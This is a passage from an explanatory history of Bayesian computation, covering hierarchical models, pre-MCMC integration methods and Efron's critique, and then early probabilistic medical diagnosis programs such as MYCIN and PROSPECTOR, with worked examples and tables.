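In the 1970s and 1980s many Bayesians wanted to fit models with dozens of unknowns, but in most cases nobody could do the integrals. Efron and Hastie (2016), in *Objective Bayes Inference and MCMC*, write that two impediments kept Bayesian theory from practical use for 200 years: choosing a prior and calculating integrals in many dimensions. Statisticians went on arguing about priors, and Little (2006), in *Calibrated Bayes*, recalls that the debates of the 1970s produced many insights but no clear winners. For those who already accepted the Bayesian argument, the integrals were now the main obstacle.

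### Hierarchical models

In a hierarchical model, the parameters of several groups come from a shared distribution, which has unknown parameters of its own. *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model* (Lindley and Smith, 1972) introduces the idea with a field trial of several crop varieties. Variety i has a true average yield θᵢ, and the experimenter observes a yield yᵢ that differs from it by a normal error with variance σ². The standard method, least squares, estimates each θᵢ by its own yᵢ and ignores the other varieties.

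An experimenter who has no reason to favour any variety holds the same prior opinion about each of them, so the θs are exchangeable in de Finetti's sense. Lindley and Smith therefore treat them as draws from a common normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². If nothing is known about μ, the posterior mean of θᵢ is

(yᵢ/σ² + ȳ/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²),

where ȳ is the average of all the yields. The manager who combined an opinion about demand with a survey used the same formula, but here the average of the varieties takes the place of the opinion. If σ and τ are equal, each estimate moves halfway from the variety's own yield towards the average.

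These estimates also appeal to frequentists. Charles Stein had shown in 1956 that other estimates can have a smaller average squared error than least squares when more than two means are estimated at once. Lindley and Smith calculate that estimates pulled towards the average will probably have a smaller average error than least squares with as few as four varieties, and almost certainly with many. They give this argument little weight because they think the Bayesian case rests on more general grounds. They warn that exchangeability is an assumption about the world, which would be wrong if some of the varieties were controls and the rest experimental.

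Their main example came from Melvin Novick, who worked on educational testing. Novick and three colleagues wanted to predict students' grades at 22 American colleges from four test scores, and the relation between scores and grades differed from college to college. They estimated an equation for each college from 1968 data, used it to predict the 1969 grades, and compared the predictions with the actual grades.

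| Data used from 1968 | Average squared error, least squares | Average squared error, hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 0.5596 | 0.5502 |
| A random quarter from each college | 0.6208 | 0.5603 |

The hierarchical model made little difference when fitted to all the data, but with a quarter of the data it cut the error by almost 10% and predicted about as well as least squares did with the full data. Lindley and Smith caution against drawing strong conclusions from one study.

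### Peaks in place of integrals

The formula for θᵢ treats σ² and τ² as known, but they rarely are. Lindley and Smith explain that a full analysis would give the variances priors as well and integrate over them, then integrate twice more, for the marginal likelihood and the posterior mean. With every reasonable prior they had considered, some of these integrals had no closed form.

Instead, they made two approximations. They used the peak of the posterior in place of its mean, and they took that peak over all the unknowns together, including the variances. At this joint peak, the θs satisfy the same equations as when the variances are known. An analyst can therefore guess the variances, calculate the θs, use them to re-estimate the variances, and repeat until the values stop changing. In a regression with ten explanatory variables, this took ten rounds.

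Lindley and Smith acknowledged that their method gives no measure of precision, such as a standard error, and is likely to be good only when the samples are fairly large and the posterior is close to normal. Both already accepted the use of priors, writing that they knew of "no reasoned argument against the Bayesian position". They gave the integrals as their reason for stopping short of a full Bayesian answer.

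The joint peak can also be badly wrong. Leonard (2021) recounts that Anthony O'Hagan showed in 1976 how far the peak over all the unknowns can lie from the peak after integrating some of them out. Fisher and Bennett had differed over a small case of this in 1912, and the gap is worse when there are many nuisance parameters. Suppose a laboratory measures each of m objects twice, always with the same error variance σ², and let S be the sum of the squared differences between each reading and its pair's average. Integrating out the true sizes of the objects first puts the peak for σ² at S/m, which is right on average. Maximising over the sizes and σ² together gives S/2m, which averages half the true variance however many objects are measured.

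In 1977 Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin published the EM algorithm, which maximizes a likelihood after averaging over unobserved quantities. Leonard notes that applying EM to the colleges problem produces important terms that Lindley and Smith's equations lack. EM made many hierarchical models easier to fit, but because it finds a maximum, it was at least as useful to frequentists as to Bayesians.

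### Eight coaching programmes

Rubin (1981), in *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments*, applied a hierarchical model to a small problem in which nearly all of the integration can be done by algebra. He analysed experiments in eight schools on whether special coaching raised scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. Each experiment gave an estimated effect yⱼ, in points, and a standard error σⱼ. The estimates ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 28, but the standard errors were between 9 and 18, so chance could explain much of the difference between schools.

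The model has ten unknowns: the eight true effects θⱼ, their mean μ and their standard deviation τ. With flat priors on μ and τ, and the standard errors treated as known, the calculation has three steps.

The first step is to integrate out the eight effects. The estimate yⱼ differs from θⱼ by a normal error, and θⱼ differs from μ by another, so yⱼ has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σⱼ² + τ².

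Second, integrate out μ. For a given τ, its posterior is normal with mean μ̂ and variance V, where

1/V = Σⱼ 1/(σⱼ² + τ²) and μ̂ = V Σⱼ yⱼ/(σⱼ² + τ²).

Third, collect what is left, which is a curve in τ alone:

p(τ | y) ∝ √V × Πⱼ (σⱼ² + τ²)^(−1/2) exp[−(yⱼ − μ̂)²/2(σⱼ² + τ²)].

This curve has no closed-form integral, but it depends only on τ. Its height relative to τ = 0 is 0.80 at τ = 5, 0.40 at 10, 0.15 at 15 and 0.05 at 20. For any τ, the estimate of each effect is a weighted average of yⱼ and μ̂, as in the field trial. The last column of the table averages these estimates over eleven values of τ, from 0 to 50 in steps of 5.

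| School | Observed effect | Standard error | Estimate if τ = 0 | Estimate if τ = 10 | Averaged over τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 11.4 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| C | −3 | 16 | 7.7 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| D | 7 | 11 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| E | −1 | 9 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| F | 1 | 11 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| G | 18 | 10 | 7.7 | 13.1 | 10.7 |
| H | 12 | 18 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 8.5 |

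School A's programme probably helped more than the others, but by much less than its own experiment suggests. The posterior standard deviation of its effect is about 8 points, compared with 15 from its own data alone.

The method of peaks fails because of the same problem. With flat priors, the joint density of the ten unknowns grows without limit as τ approaches zero and all the effects approach μ, so a search for the peak gives every school an estimated effect of 7.7. Lindley and Smith had warned that with the usual vague priors for the variances of treatments and blocks, the estimated effects all come out as zero.

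Rubin also used simulation. He drew a value of τ from its curve, then a value of μ given τ, then eight effects given both, and repeated the process. The draws gave a range for each effect and for the largest of the eight, which has no convenient formula. He simulated new results from the same eight schools in the same way, to see whether the model produced data like the data he had.

Although the integral was easy to compute, statisticians still had to choose a prior. A prior that is flat in τ² instead of τ raises the estimate for School A from 11.4 to about 14.6. Jeffreys had recommended the prior 1/τ for an ordinary standard deviation, but it fails here because the area under the posterior near τ = 0 is infinite. With only eight schools, the data provide little information about how much the programmes differ.

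### Without the normal curve

The algebra works because the sum of two normal errors is also normal. If the schools had instead reported how many pupils passed an examination, each school's likelihood would have the same form as the coin's, and combining it with a normal distribution of the schools' log-odds of passing would give an integral with no closed form.

Analysts could still solve a small problem of this kind in 1980. Once μ and τ are fixed, the schools are conditionally independent, so the eight-dimensional integral splits into eight one-dimensional integrals. With 20 points per unknown, there are 400 combinations of μ and τ, and each requires 160 evaluations, for a total of 64,000. A grid over all ten unknowns together would require about 10¹³.

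The splitting helps much less when each group has several parameters. Novick's 22 colleges each had five coefficients, one for each test and a constant. The coefficients had five means, and a matrix of 15 numbers described how they varied together. If the errors are normal and have the same variance at every college, algebra can remove either the coefficients and means, leaving 16 unknowns, or the variances, leaving the 110 coefficients, but not both. A grid with 20 points for each of the 16 unknowns has 6.6 × 10²⁰ points. Evaluating them all at a million a second would take about 21 million years. If the outcome had been passing or failing, each college would have needed a five-dimensional integral at each of the 10²⁶ grid points for the 20 shared unknowns.

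### Importance sampling

Econometricians met the same obstacle in models where several equations together determine quantities such as income, consumption and prices. The posteriors for the coefficients mostly belong to no standard family. Teun Kloek and Herman van Dijk, in Rotterdam, proposed importance sampling for these posteriors in 1978. In *From EM to Data Augmentation*, Tanner and Wong (2010) credit Kloek and van Dijk with applying the method systematically.

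The analyst chooses a distribution q(θ) that resembles the posterior and is easy to draw from, such as a normal or Student distribution centred on the peak. Each draw θᵢ then receives a weight

wᵢ = p(x | θᵢ) p(θᵢ) / q(θᵢ),

and the posterior mean of any quantity g(θ) is approximately Σ wᵢ g(θᵢ) / Σ wᵢ. The weights correct for drawing too often in some regions and too rarely in others. Nobody has to know the marginal likelihood in advance, because it would multiply the top and bottom of the fraction equally.

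The number of draws does not have to grow as a grid does, but the accuracy depends heavily on how well q matches the posterior. Suppose both are normal with the same centre, but q is 1.5 times as wide in every direction. In two dimensions, 10,000 weighted draws give about the same accuracy as 6,900 draws from the posterior. In 20 dimensions they are equivalent to about 250, and in 50 dimensions to about one, because a single draw tends to have most of the weight. If q is too narrow, the result can be worse, because rare draws in the tails then receive very large weights.

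Some Bayesians disliked the method on principle. O'Hagan's 1987 paper "Monte Carlo is fundamentally unsound" objected, among other things, that two analysts could evaluate the posterior at the same points and still report different answers, because they had drawn the points from different distributions q. Under the likelihood principle, the choice of q is irrelevant and should not affect the answer.

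### The Nottingham programs

In 1982 John Naylor and Adrian Smith published a method based on Gauss–Hermite quadrature rules, which place a few points so that they give exact integrals for a normal curve multiplied by any polynomial up to a certain degree. The three-point rule uses the centre of the curve and the points 1.73 standard deviations on either side.

The coin example shows how accurate such a rule can be. The posterior is closer to normal for the log-odds, log(θ/(1−θ)), than for θ. After seven heads in ten tosses, the posterior on the log-odds scale peaks at 0.693, and the fitted normal curve has a standard deviation of 0.612. With three evaluations of the likelihood, the rule gives a marginal likelihood of 0.000754, compared with the exact value of 1/1320, or 0.000758.

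With several parameters, the program guesses their means, variances and correlations, places its points accordingly, calculates better values, and uses those to place the points again. The analyst may also transform the parameters to make the posterior more nearly normal. Each added parameter still multiplies the number of points. Tanner and Wong report that the Nottingham group had success with up to six dimensions by 1985. Green and colleagues recall that, until MCMC arrived, only these computational methods seemed to offer much chance of making Bayesian statistics practical.

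### Laplace's method again

Lindley revived Laplace's approximation for general posterior averages in 1980, in a form that needs third derivatives of the likelihood. Luke Tierney and Joseph Kadane found a simpler and more accurate version in 1986. They observed that a posterior mean is a ratio of two integrals, so errors common to both cancel.

Let L(θ) be the logarithm of the prior times the likelihood, with its peak at θ̂, and let σ be the standard deviation of the normal curve fitted there. To find the posterior mean of a positive quantity g(θ), add its logarithm to form L*(θ) = L(θ) + log g(θ), and find the peak θ* and standard deviation σ* of that curve. Then

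E[g(θ) | x] ≈ (σ*/σ) exp[L*(θ*) − L(θ̂)].

For the coin with g(θ) = θ, Laplace's formula overestimates the lower integral by 6.6% and the upper one by 5.8%, but their ratio is wrong by only 0.8%. With n observations, each integral has a relative error of order 1/n and the ratio has an error of order 1/n². The table compares the result with the peak of the posterior, which Lindley and Smith would have used.

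| Tosses | Heads | Exact posterior mean | Peak | Tierney and Kadane's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.6667 | 0.7000 | 0.6616 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.6818 | 0.7000 | 0.6804 |
| 40 | 28 | 0.6905 | 0.7000 | 0.6901 |

Each doubling of the data roughly halves the error of the peak and cuts the error of the formula almost to a quarter.

The amount of calculation grows slowly with the number of parameters, since the method takes two maximisations and two matrices of second derivatives. But Tanner and Wong point out that the sample size fixes the accuracy, so the analyst cannot improve it by computing for longer. This limits hierarchical models most, because each new group adds parameters. In the coaching problem, the curve for τ peaks at zero, the edge of its range, so a normal curve centred there describes it poorly.

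The next table compares the three methods. The second column assumes five points per parameter, and the third assumes the importance function that is 1.5 times too wide.

| Unknowns | Quadrature points | Worth of 10,000 importance draws | Second derivatives in each Laplace matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 6,900 | 3 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 3,300 | 21 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 1,600 | 55 |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 250 | 210 |
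| 50 | 8.9 × 10³⁴ | 1 | 1,275 |

Choosing among the methods took some skill. At the 1987 Valencia meeting, van Dijk suggested Laplace's method, or importance sampling from a Student distribution, for a posterior with one peak and little skew. If a change of variables would make the posterior more regular, he recommended Naylor and Smith's quadrature. If the analyst knew only that the posterior had one peak, he advised importance sampling that adjusts the sampling distribution q as it runs.

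### Software

Around 1980, a researcher could run an analysis of variance or a regression with a standard package on the university's mainframe. BMD dated from the early 1960s, and SPSS and SAS were in wide use. GLIM, which appeared in 1974, fitted models for counts and proportions by maximum likelihood. Bayesian programs were fewer and narrower. Novick's group at the University of Iowa wrote CADA, an interactive program that guided users through standard analyses with prompts, and Arnold Zellner's group at Chicago had a regression program called BRAP. Both mostly handled models in which conjugate priors or algebra made numerical integration unnecessary.

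Computer time was also expensive. Tanner and Wong describe university mainframes whose users were billed for every second of processing and every page of memory. By 1987 most research departments had their own machines, which staff could leave running overnight at almost no cost. The Nottingham group also had a quadrature program called Bayes 4. Smith told the Valencia meeting that year that better algorithms and desktop workstations seemed to have removed "whatever excuses were hitherto historically available" for the absence of general Bayesian software. Zellner concluded that a Bayesian era had arrived in econometrics and statistics. The papers at the meeting relied almost entirely on quadrature, importance sampling and Laplace's method, so the era envisaged was one of models with a handful of parameters.

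### Efron asks why

Bradley Efron asked a conference of Bayesians why scientists did most of their data analysis without Bayesian methods, and published the talk as *Why Isn't Everyone a Bayesian?* (Efron, 1986). He argued mainly from practical examples in which the Bayesian approach was difficult and a frequentist solution relatively easy, and ended with four reasons why the ideas of Fisher, Neyman, Pearson and Wald had pushed Bayesian theory aside.

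The first is ease of use. He wrote that Fisher's theory gives answers on "an easy and almost automatic basis". This advantage was mostly computational. In 1986 a biologist with pass-or-fail data from 22 laboratories could get maximum likelihood estimates from GLIM, while a Bayesian needed a specialist to choose a numerical method and check it.

Another of Efron's reasons, division of labour, is partly about computation. A frequentist can solve the interesting part of a complicated problem separately, sometimes with the help of the sampling plan. For example, a survey agency can estimate average income from a random sample without modelling the whole population. A full Bayesian analysis needs a joint prior for the incomes of everyone in the population, which the analyst must specify as well as integrate.

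Of Efron's four reasons, one is chiefly computational and one partly so. Faster computers would not have removed the other two, model building and objectivity. Efron held that frequentists paid more attention to choosing a model before inference. Rubin's check of simulated results against real ones was a Bayesian attempt to do the same. On objectivity, Efron wrote that the frequentists had taken "the high ground". He thought none of the four reasons insurmountable and noted some Bayesian efforts on all of them, but added that far more would be needed to fulfil Lindley's prediction that statistics would be Bayesian in the twenty-first century.

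Efron's article was followed by five comments, of which Lindley's was the fiercest. *The Efron transition?* (Gelman, 2017) reproduces parts of it. Efron's last example concerned the product of two unknown quantities, θ₁θ₂. Lindley called it typical of frequentists' impractical discussions, "full of Greek letters, as if this unusual alphabet was a repository of truth". Efron joked in reply that he had reported the attack to the Friends of the Greek Alphabet.

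Lindley complained that most statisticians knew only a parody of the Bayesian argument, one that adds a "woolly prior" to frequentist methods. He wrote that they saw the parody was absurd and so rejected the actual argument.

An example with an easy integral illustrates the dispute. Suppose 100 quantities are each measured once, with a standard error of 1, and the squares of the readings average 5. The goal is to estimate the sum of the squares of the true values. Measurement error adds 1 to each square on average, so the sum should be about 500 − 100 = 400. With a flat prior on each quantity, the posterior mean of each square is the squared reading plus 1, which makes the sum 600, with a posterior standard deviation of only 47. The flat prior seems harmless for one quantity, but for 100 together it expresses near-certainty that the values are enormous. Frequentists could cite such cases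 against automatic Bayesian inference, and Lindley could answer that nobody holds that prior.

A hierarchical model corrects the answer. If the 100 quantities come from a normal distribution centred on zero, the readings give an estimate of 4 for its variance. Each estimate then shrinks to 0.8 of its reading, with a posterior variance of 0.8, and the posterior mean of the sum of squares is 100 × (0.64 × 5 + 0.8), or 400. Lindley's preferred kind of prior therefore solves the problem, but outside normal models it also led to the integrals that nobody could compute.

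Wasserman (2008) was a graduate student when Efron's article first appeared. In *Why isn't Everyone a Bayesian?*, a commentary on the reprinted article, he recalls that Bayesians were then "saviors or crackpots depending on who you asked", and that philosophical arguments for and against them were common but applications were not. He credits MCMC with the later abundance of applications. He also observes that frequentist thinking still dominated statistics in 2008, for the reasons Efron had given.

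## Why early artificial intelligence gave up probability, 1959–1985

Some of the first computer programs for medical diagnosis used Bayes' theorem, and several were as accurate as experienced doctors. By the mid-1970s, however, most artificial intelligence (AI) researchers working on diagnosis had turned to if–then rules with numerical scores. Few of them rejected priors on principle, but they believed that a realistic Bayesian model needed more probabilities than anyone could supply and was a poor way to represent what experts know.

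### Programs that used Bayes' theorem

In diagnosis, the unknown is which disease on a list the patient has. Each disease's prior probability is its frequency among a clinic's patients, and its likelihood is the probability that it produces this patient's findings (symptoms, signs and test results).

Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed in 1959 that doctors should reason this way with a computer's help. According to Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992), in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, their model made two simplifying assumptions. The patient has exactly one of the listed diseases, and the findings are conditionally independent once the disease is known. The posterior probability of disease d after findings f₁ to f_q is then

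P(d | f₁, …, f_q) = P(d) P(f₁ | d) ⋯ P(f_q | d) / Σ P(d′) P(f₁ | d′) ⋯ P(f_q | d′),

where the sum runs over every disease d′ on the list. Heckerman and colleagues call this the simple-Bayes model. Its critics called it "Idiot's Bayes".

In 1961 Warner, Toronto and colleagues applied the model to congenital heart disease in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*. They listed 33 diagnoses, including a normal heart, and 50 findings, which made a table of 1,650 probabilities. The numbers came from published data, the records of 1,035 patients referred to their laboratory, and estimates for defects too rare to count. They defined each probability as a frequency in a large sample of patients, so even a strict frequentist could have accepted the calculation wherever the counts existed.

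Their worked example has two diseases, with frequencies of 0.23 and 0.77, and three symptoms. The symptoms occur with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6 in the first disease and 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 in the second. A patient has the first and third symptoms but not the second. Multiplying each disease's frequency by the probabilities of these findings gives 0.23 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.0041, for the first disease and 0.77 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.2464, for the second, so the second disease has a probability of 0.98.

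Absent symptoms mattered in real cases too. One adult patient's present symptoms pointed to tetralogy of Fallot, a combination of heart defects. When the program also counted the absent symptoms, it gave that diagnosis a probability of only 0.11 and gave 0.83 to isolated pulmonary stenosis, a narrowing of the outlet to the lungs, which surgeons later confirmed. Over 36 patients, the program's most probable diagnosis was right at least as often as the diagnoses of three experienced cardiologists, but Warner and colleagues thought 36 cases were too few to measure accuracy.

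A doctor using this program filled in a checklist, someone punched it onto a card, and the computer printed every disease with a probability above 1%. *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, a later commentary on Ledley and Lusted's paper, explains that computers could then run jobs only in batches, so a program could not question the doctor step by step.

In 1968, Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett wrote a program that suggested which test to do next by looking one step ahead. For each test, it calculated how much the result would improve the decision on average, subtracted the cost of the test, and chose the best. An exact solution would have to compare every strategy of the form "do this test, and if it is positive, do that one", and 20 possible tests give more than a million strategies. Looking only one step ahead can miss two tests that are useful only together, but Heckerman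 and colleagues report that this shortcut did not significantly reduce the program's accuracy on congenital heart disease.

The most thorough early trial took place at the General Infirmary in Leeds in 1971. The surgeon F. T. de Dombal and four colleagues studied 304 patients who arrived with sudden abdominal pain. A registrar, a doctor of middle rank, examined each patient, and the researchers entered the findings into a Bayesian program. They kept the program's diagnosis from the clinical team, then compared it and the clinicians' diagnoses with the final one, which usually came from an operation.

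| | Most senior doctor to see the patient | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, of 304 | 242 (79.6%) | 279 (91.8%) |
| Appendicitis recognised, of 85 cases | 75 | 84 |
| Pain with no serious cause diagnosed as appendicitis, of 149 cases | 27 | 6 |

Registrars, whose findings the program used, were right 77.0% of the time. The senior doctors often saw the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer, so the comparison, if anything, favoured them. In eight of the program's 25 failures, the patient had a condition that was not on its list of seven, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst.

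In a longer report covering 552 patients, de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks gave accuracies of 91.5% for the program and 81.2% for the senior doctors. The doctors had also improved during the trial. The proportion of appendices that burst before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, then rose back towards its earlier level after the trial ended in August 1972. De Dombal and colleagues suggested that constant feedback and having to record their findings in a disciplined way had helped the doctors. In a multicentre trial published in 1986, the accuracy of initial diagnoses also rose, from 45.6% to 65.3%.

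### Counting the probabilities

All these programs relied on the simple-Bayes assumptions. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, by Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, gives the number of probabilities needed without them. The prior probabilities of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of n diseases must add up to one, so 2ⁿ − 1 of them must be specified. With m findings, each combination of diseases needs another 2ᵐ − 1 probabilities for the possible patterns of findings.

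A full probability model of 10 diseases and 20 findings requires 1,023 priors and 1,024 × 1,048,575, or about 1.07 billion, conditional probabilities. If the patient has exactly one disease and the findings are conditionally independent given the disease, the model requires 209 probabilities. These are 9 priors, because the tenth follows from the others, and 10 × 20 conditional probabilities. The last column of the table assumes that an expert states one probability a minute for 40 hours a week.

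| Assumptions | Priors | Conditional probabilities | Time to state them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,023 | 1,073,740,800 | 8,600 years |
| Exactly one disease | 9 | 10,485,750 | 84 years |
| Conditional independence | 1,023 | 20,480 | 9 weeks |
| Both | 9 | 200 | 3½ hours |

At this size, the obstacle was getting the probabilities. Once it had them, a computer of 1970 could easily have added up the 1,024 terms of the marginal likelihood. But hospital records could not have provided the probabilities, because most of the million patterns of findings would never have occurred in any patient.

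For larger problems, the sum was also impossible to compute. Internist-1, a program for general medicine that its developers later renamed QMR, covered some 600 diseases and 4,000 findings. Those diseases can occur in about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ combinations. Even under both simplifying assumptions, the full table would have 2.4 million conditional probabilities. The developers instead used their own scoring scheme, which could handle patients with several diseases.

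### What the assumptions cost

The assumption of conditional independence fails when two findings tend to occur together for reasons other than the disease. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 0.1, and a finding is nine times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. The finding raises the odds of disease from 1:9 to 1:1, a posterior probability of 0.5. If the checklist also contains a second finding that always accompanies the first, the model multiplies the odds by nine again and gives 0.9, although the doctor has learned nothing new. To avoid this error, Warner and colleagues left clubbed fingers off their list, because nearly all the heart patients who had them also had severe cyanosis, a blue colour of the skin. They made clubbing part of the definition of severe cyanosis instead.

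This double counting exaggerates probabilities more than it changes their order, which may be why programs that used the assumption could still name the right disease so often. But the problem gets worse with more findings. Heckerman and colleagues cite one group who found that a simple-Bayes program became significantly less accurate as they added findings, and who attributed the decline to violations of conditional independence.

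The assumption that a patient has exactly one disease fails for patients who have two. For example, two unrelated diseases might each affect 1% of patients. Each causes its own characteristic finding 90% of the time, and each finding occurs in only one in a thousand patients without its disease. For a patient with both findings, a model that allows any combination of diseases gives each disease a probability of about 0.90, and a probability of 0.81 that the patient has both. A model that assumes exactly one disease gives each a probability of 0.5. A doctor who trusted the second model would look for evidence to decide between the diseases, even though the patient probably needs treatment for both.

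In some fields the assumption does little harm. Heckerman and colleagues considered it reasonable for diseases of the lymph nodes, because two diseases almost never affect the same part of the same node.

### Reasons for abandoning probability

The objection that AI researchers remembered best came from John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two logicians in the field who had not tried the method. In a 1969 paper on the philosophical problems of AI, they sought a formal language in which a machine could state ordinary facts and draw conclusions from them. They accepted that such a language would eventually need statements about probabilities, but they argued against attaching a probability to every sentence. It was unclear how to do this for sentences about "all" or "some" things in a way that matched people's convictions. They also wrote that the information needed to assign numerical probabilities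 is not ordinarily available, so a formalism that required them would be "epistemologically inadequate", meaning that people could not use it in practice to express the facts they have.

McCarthy and Hayes's objection resembles the old complaint about priors, but it also applies to likelihoods. A statistician who fits a normal distribution has to justify a prior for two parameters, and the formula for the distribution then gives the likelihood of any data. McCarthy and Hayes were thinking of everyday knowledge, for which no such formula exists, so the likelihoods were as hard to find as the priors.

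Gorry's 1973 criticism carried more weight with people who built diagnostic programs because he had written Bayesian ones himself. Henrion and colleagues cite him among those who had come to see the approach as hopelessly intractable and unable to express the rich structure of human knowledge. A table of conditional probabilities reduces a physician's understanding of how a failing kidney produces each symptom to one number per symptom. A doctor who disagreed with the program's conclusion could look at the numbers but could not find a line of reasoning to correct.

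Other difficulties had little to do with probability. Henrion and colleagues note that many early systems were awkward to use and that their developers paid little attention to how doctors worked, though the Leeds group had taken care to provide forms and printouts in plain English. Henrion and colleagues suspect, however, that the decisive factor was the arrival of an attractive alternative, the rule-based expert system, which stores an expert's knowledge as if–then rules and chains them together. Many of the researchers who developed these systems had little experience of probability theory or interest in it.

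### MYCIN's certainty factors

In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and others at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program for diagnosing and treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Under one of its rules, a bacterium that takes up a dye called the Gram stain, is round and grows in chains is probably a streptococcus. The rule carried a score of 0.7.

Shortliffe and Buchanan reported that an expert might agree with the 0.7 yet refuse to say that the same facts supported the opposite conclusion to degree 0.3. Probability theory requires the two numbers to add up to one. They therefore defined a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how much the evidence e changes belief in the hypothesis h. When the evidence raises the probability,

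CF = [P(h | e) − P(h)] / [1 − P(h)],

which is the share of the initial doubt that the evidence removes. When the evidence lowers the probability, the divisor is P(h). In practice the experts stated the factors directly, and nobody calculated them from probabilities.

If two rules with positive factors x and y support the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them as

x + y − xy.

If one rule supports streptococcus with a factor of 0.7 and another with 0.4, the combined factor is 0.7 + 0.4 − (0.7 × 0.4), or 0.82. The order of the rules doesn't matter, and no amount of partial evidence takes the total above 1. When a rule's condition was itself uncertain, MYCIN multiplied the rule's factor by the certainty of the condition. If the certainty that the organism grew in chains was only 0.5, the first rule contributed 0.35. Each step took one line of arithmetic, and the developers could add a rule without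 revising any probability table.

J. Barclay Adams showed in 1976 that MYCIN's combining rule depends on assumptions about independence. By definition, 1 − CF is the fraction of the doubt that remains after the evidence, P(not h | e) / P(not h). The rule multiplies these fractions, since 1 − (x + y − xy) = (1 − x)(1 − y). In the example, the remaining fraction is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Bayes' theorem gives the same result if the two findings are independent both among patients without the disease and among all patients. Two symptoms of the same disease are normally not independent among all patients, because those who have the disease tend to have both.

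The error can be sizeable. Suppose the prior probability of streptococcus is 0.2. By the definition, a factor of 0.7 raises it to 0.76 and a factor of 0.4 raises it to 0.52. The two factors combine to 0.82, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86. If the findings are conditionally independent given streptococcus and given its absence, Bayes' theorem gives 0.93.

Adams also pointed out that certainty factors can rank hypotheses in the wrong order. If evidence raises one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9, its factor is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. If the same evidence raises another from 0.2 to 0.8, its factor is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis gets the higher score. This matters because, as Henrion and colleagues explain, MYCIN effectively used the factors as relative probabilities of infections when it suggested a treatment.

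David Heckerman proposed a different definition in 1986, one that makes the combining rule exact. Let λ be the likelihood ratio, P(e | h) / P(e | not h), and for evidence in favour set

CF = (λ − 1)/λ.

A factor of 0.7 then means a likelihood ratio of 3.33, and 0.4 means 1.67. Their product, 5.56, converts back to 0.82. MYCIN had therefore been multiplying likelihood ratios, as Turing's codebreakers did when they added decibans, and it relied on the same assumption of conditional independence. Heckerman and colleagues add that with more than two possible diseases, this assumption is stronger than the simple-Bayes model's, because the findings must also be independent among all patients with other diseases, taken as one group.

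Heckerman's definition also shows what MYCIN left out by not asking for priors. A combined factor of 0.82 raises a prior probability of 0.2 to 0.58, but a prior of 0.01 to only 0.05. Henrion and colleagues give the example of mononucleosis, which is fairly common, and Hodgkin's disease, which is rare and malignant. The two can look alike under the microscope, so how common each one is can be essential to the diagnosis. Doctors know roughly which diseases are rare, even when they can't give a precise figure, but MYCIN had no way to use that knowledge.

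### Rules that interact

Rules were attractive mainly because each could be applied on its own. This works in logic, where "if two lines are parallel, they do not meet" holds whatever else is true. Certainty factors treated uncertain rules the same way, but how strongly an uncertain rule supports its conclusion can depend on what else is known.

Heckerman and colleagues imagine a patient with peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, and a rule that peritonitis supports appendicitis with a factor of 0.7. If the patient has vaginal bleeding, a ruptured ectopic pregnancy becomes more probable, and so does peritonitis. The rule then raises the score for appendicitis, even though appendicitis has become less probable because the pregnancy would account for the peritonitis. Programmers could write special rules for such cases, but Bayes' theorem gives the right answer without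 them.

Rules also run only from finding to disease. Doctors find it easier to judge how often a disease produces a finding, and that probability is usually more stable. The probability that a patient with a cough has influenza changes with every epidemic, while the probability that influenza causes a cough hardly changes. Someone using Bayes' theorem can ask the expert for the stable probability and use it to calculate how likely the disease is given the finding.

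### PROSPECTOR's likelihood ratios

Richard Duda, Peter Hart and their colleagues at SRI International in California stayed closer to probability in PROSPECTOR, a program from the late 1970s that helped geologists judge whether a site was likely to contain ore. Each of its rules had two likelihood ratios, one for when the evidence was present and one for when it was absent.

Suppose a certain mineral occurs at 60% of sites with a copper deposit and at 2% of sites without one. The odds of copper are multiplied by 0.6/0.02, or 30, if the mineral is present, and by 0.4/0.98, or 0.41, if it is absent. A prior probability of 1% would then rise to 23% or fall to 0.4%. When the geologist was unsure whether the mineral was present, PROSPECTOR used a probability between these two.

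Experts supplied more probabilities than the model needed, and these could contradict each other. The figures above imply that the mineral occurs at 0.6 × 1% + 2% × 99%, or 2.6%, of all sites. Suppose the geologist separately says 10%. A straight average of 23% and 0.4%, weighted by 10% and 90%, then gives copper a probability of 2.7%, nearly triple the original 1%, even though the geologist has learned nothing about the site. The developers fixed this by adjusting the interpolation so that it gave the stated prior of 1% in such cases. This made the program usable, but Henrion and colleagues note that its updating rules were not exactly consistent with any coherent set of probabilities.

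### Two other theories of uncertainty

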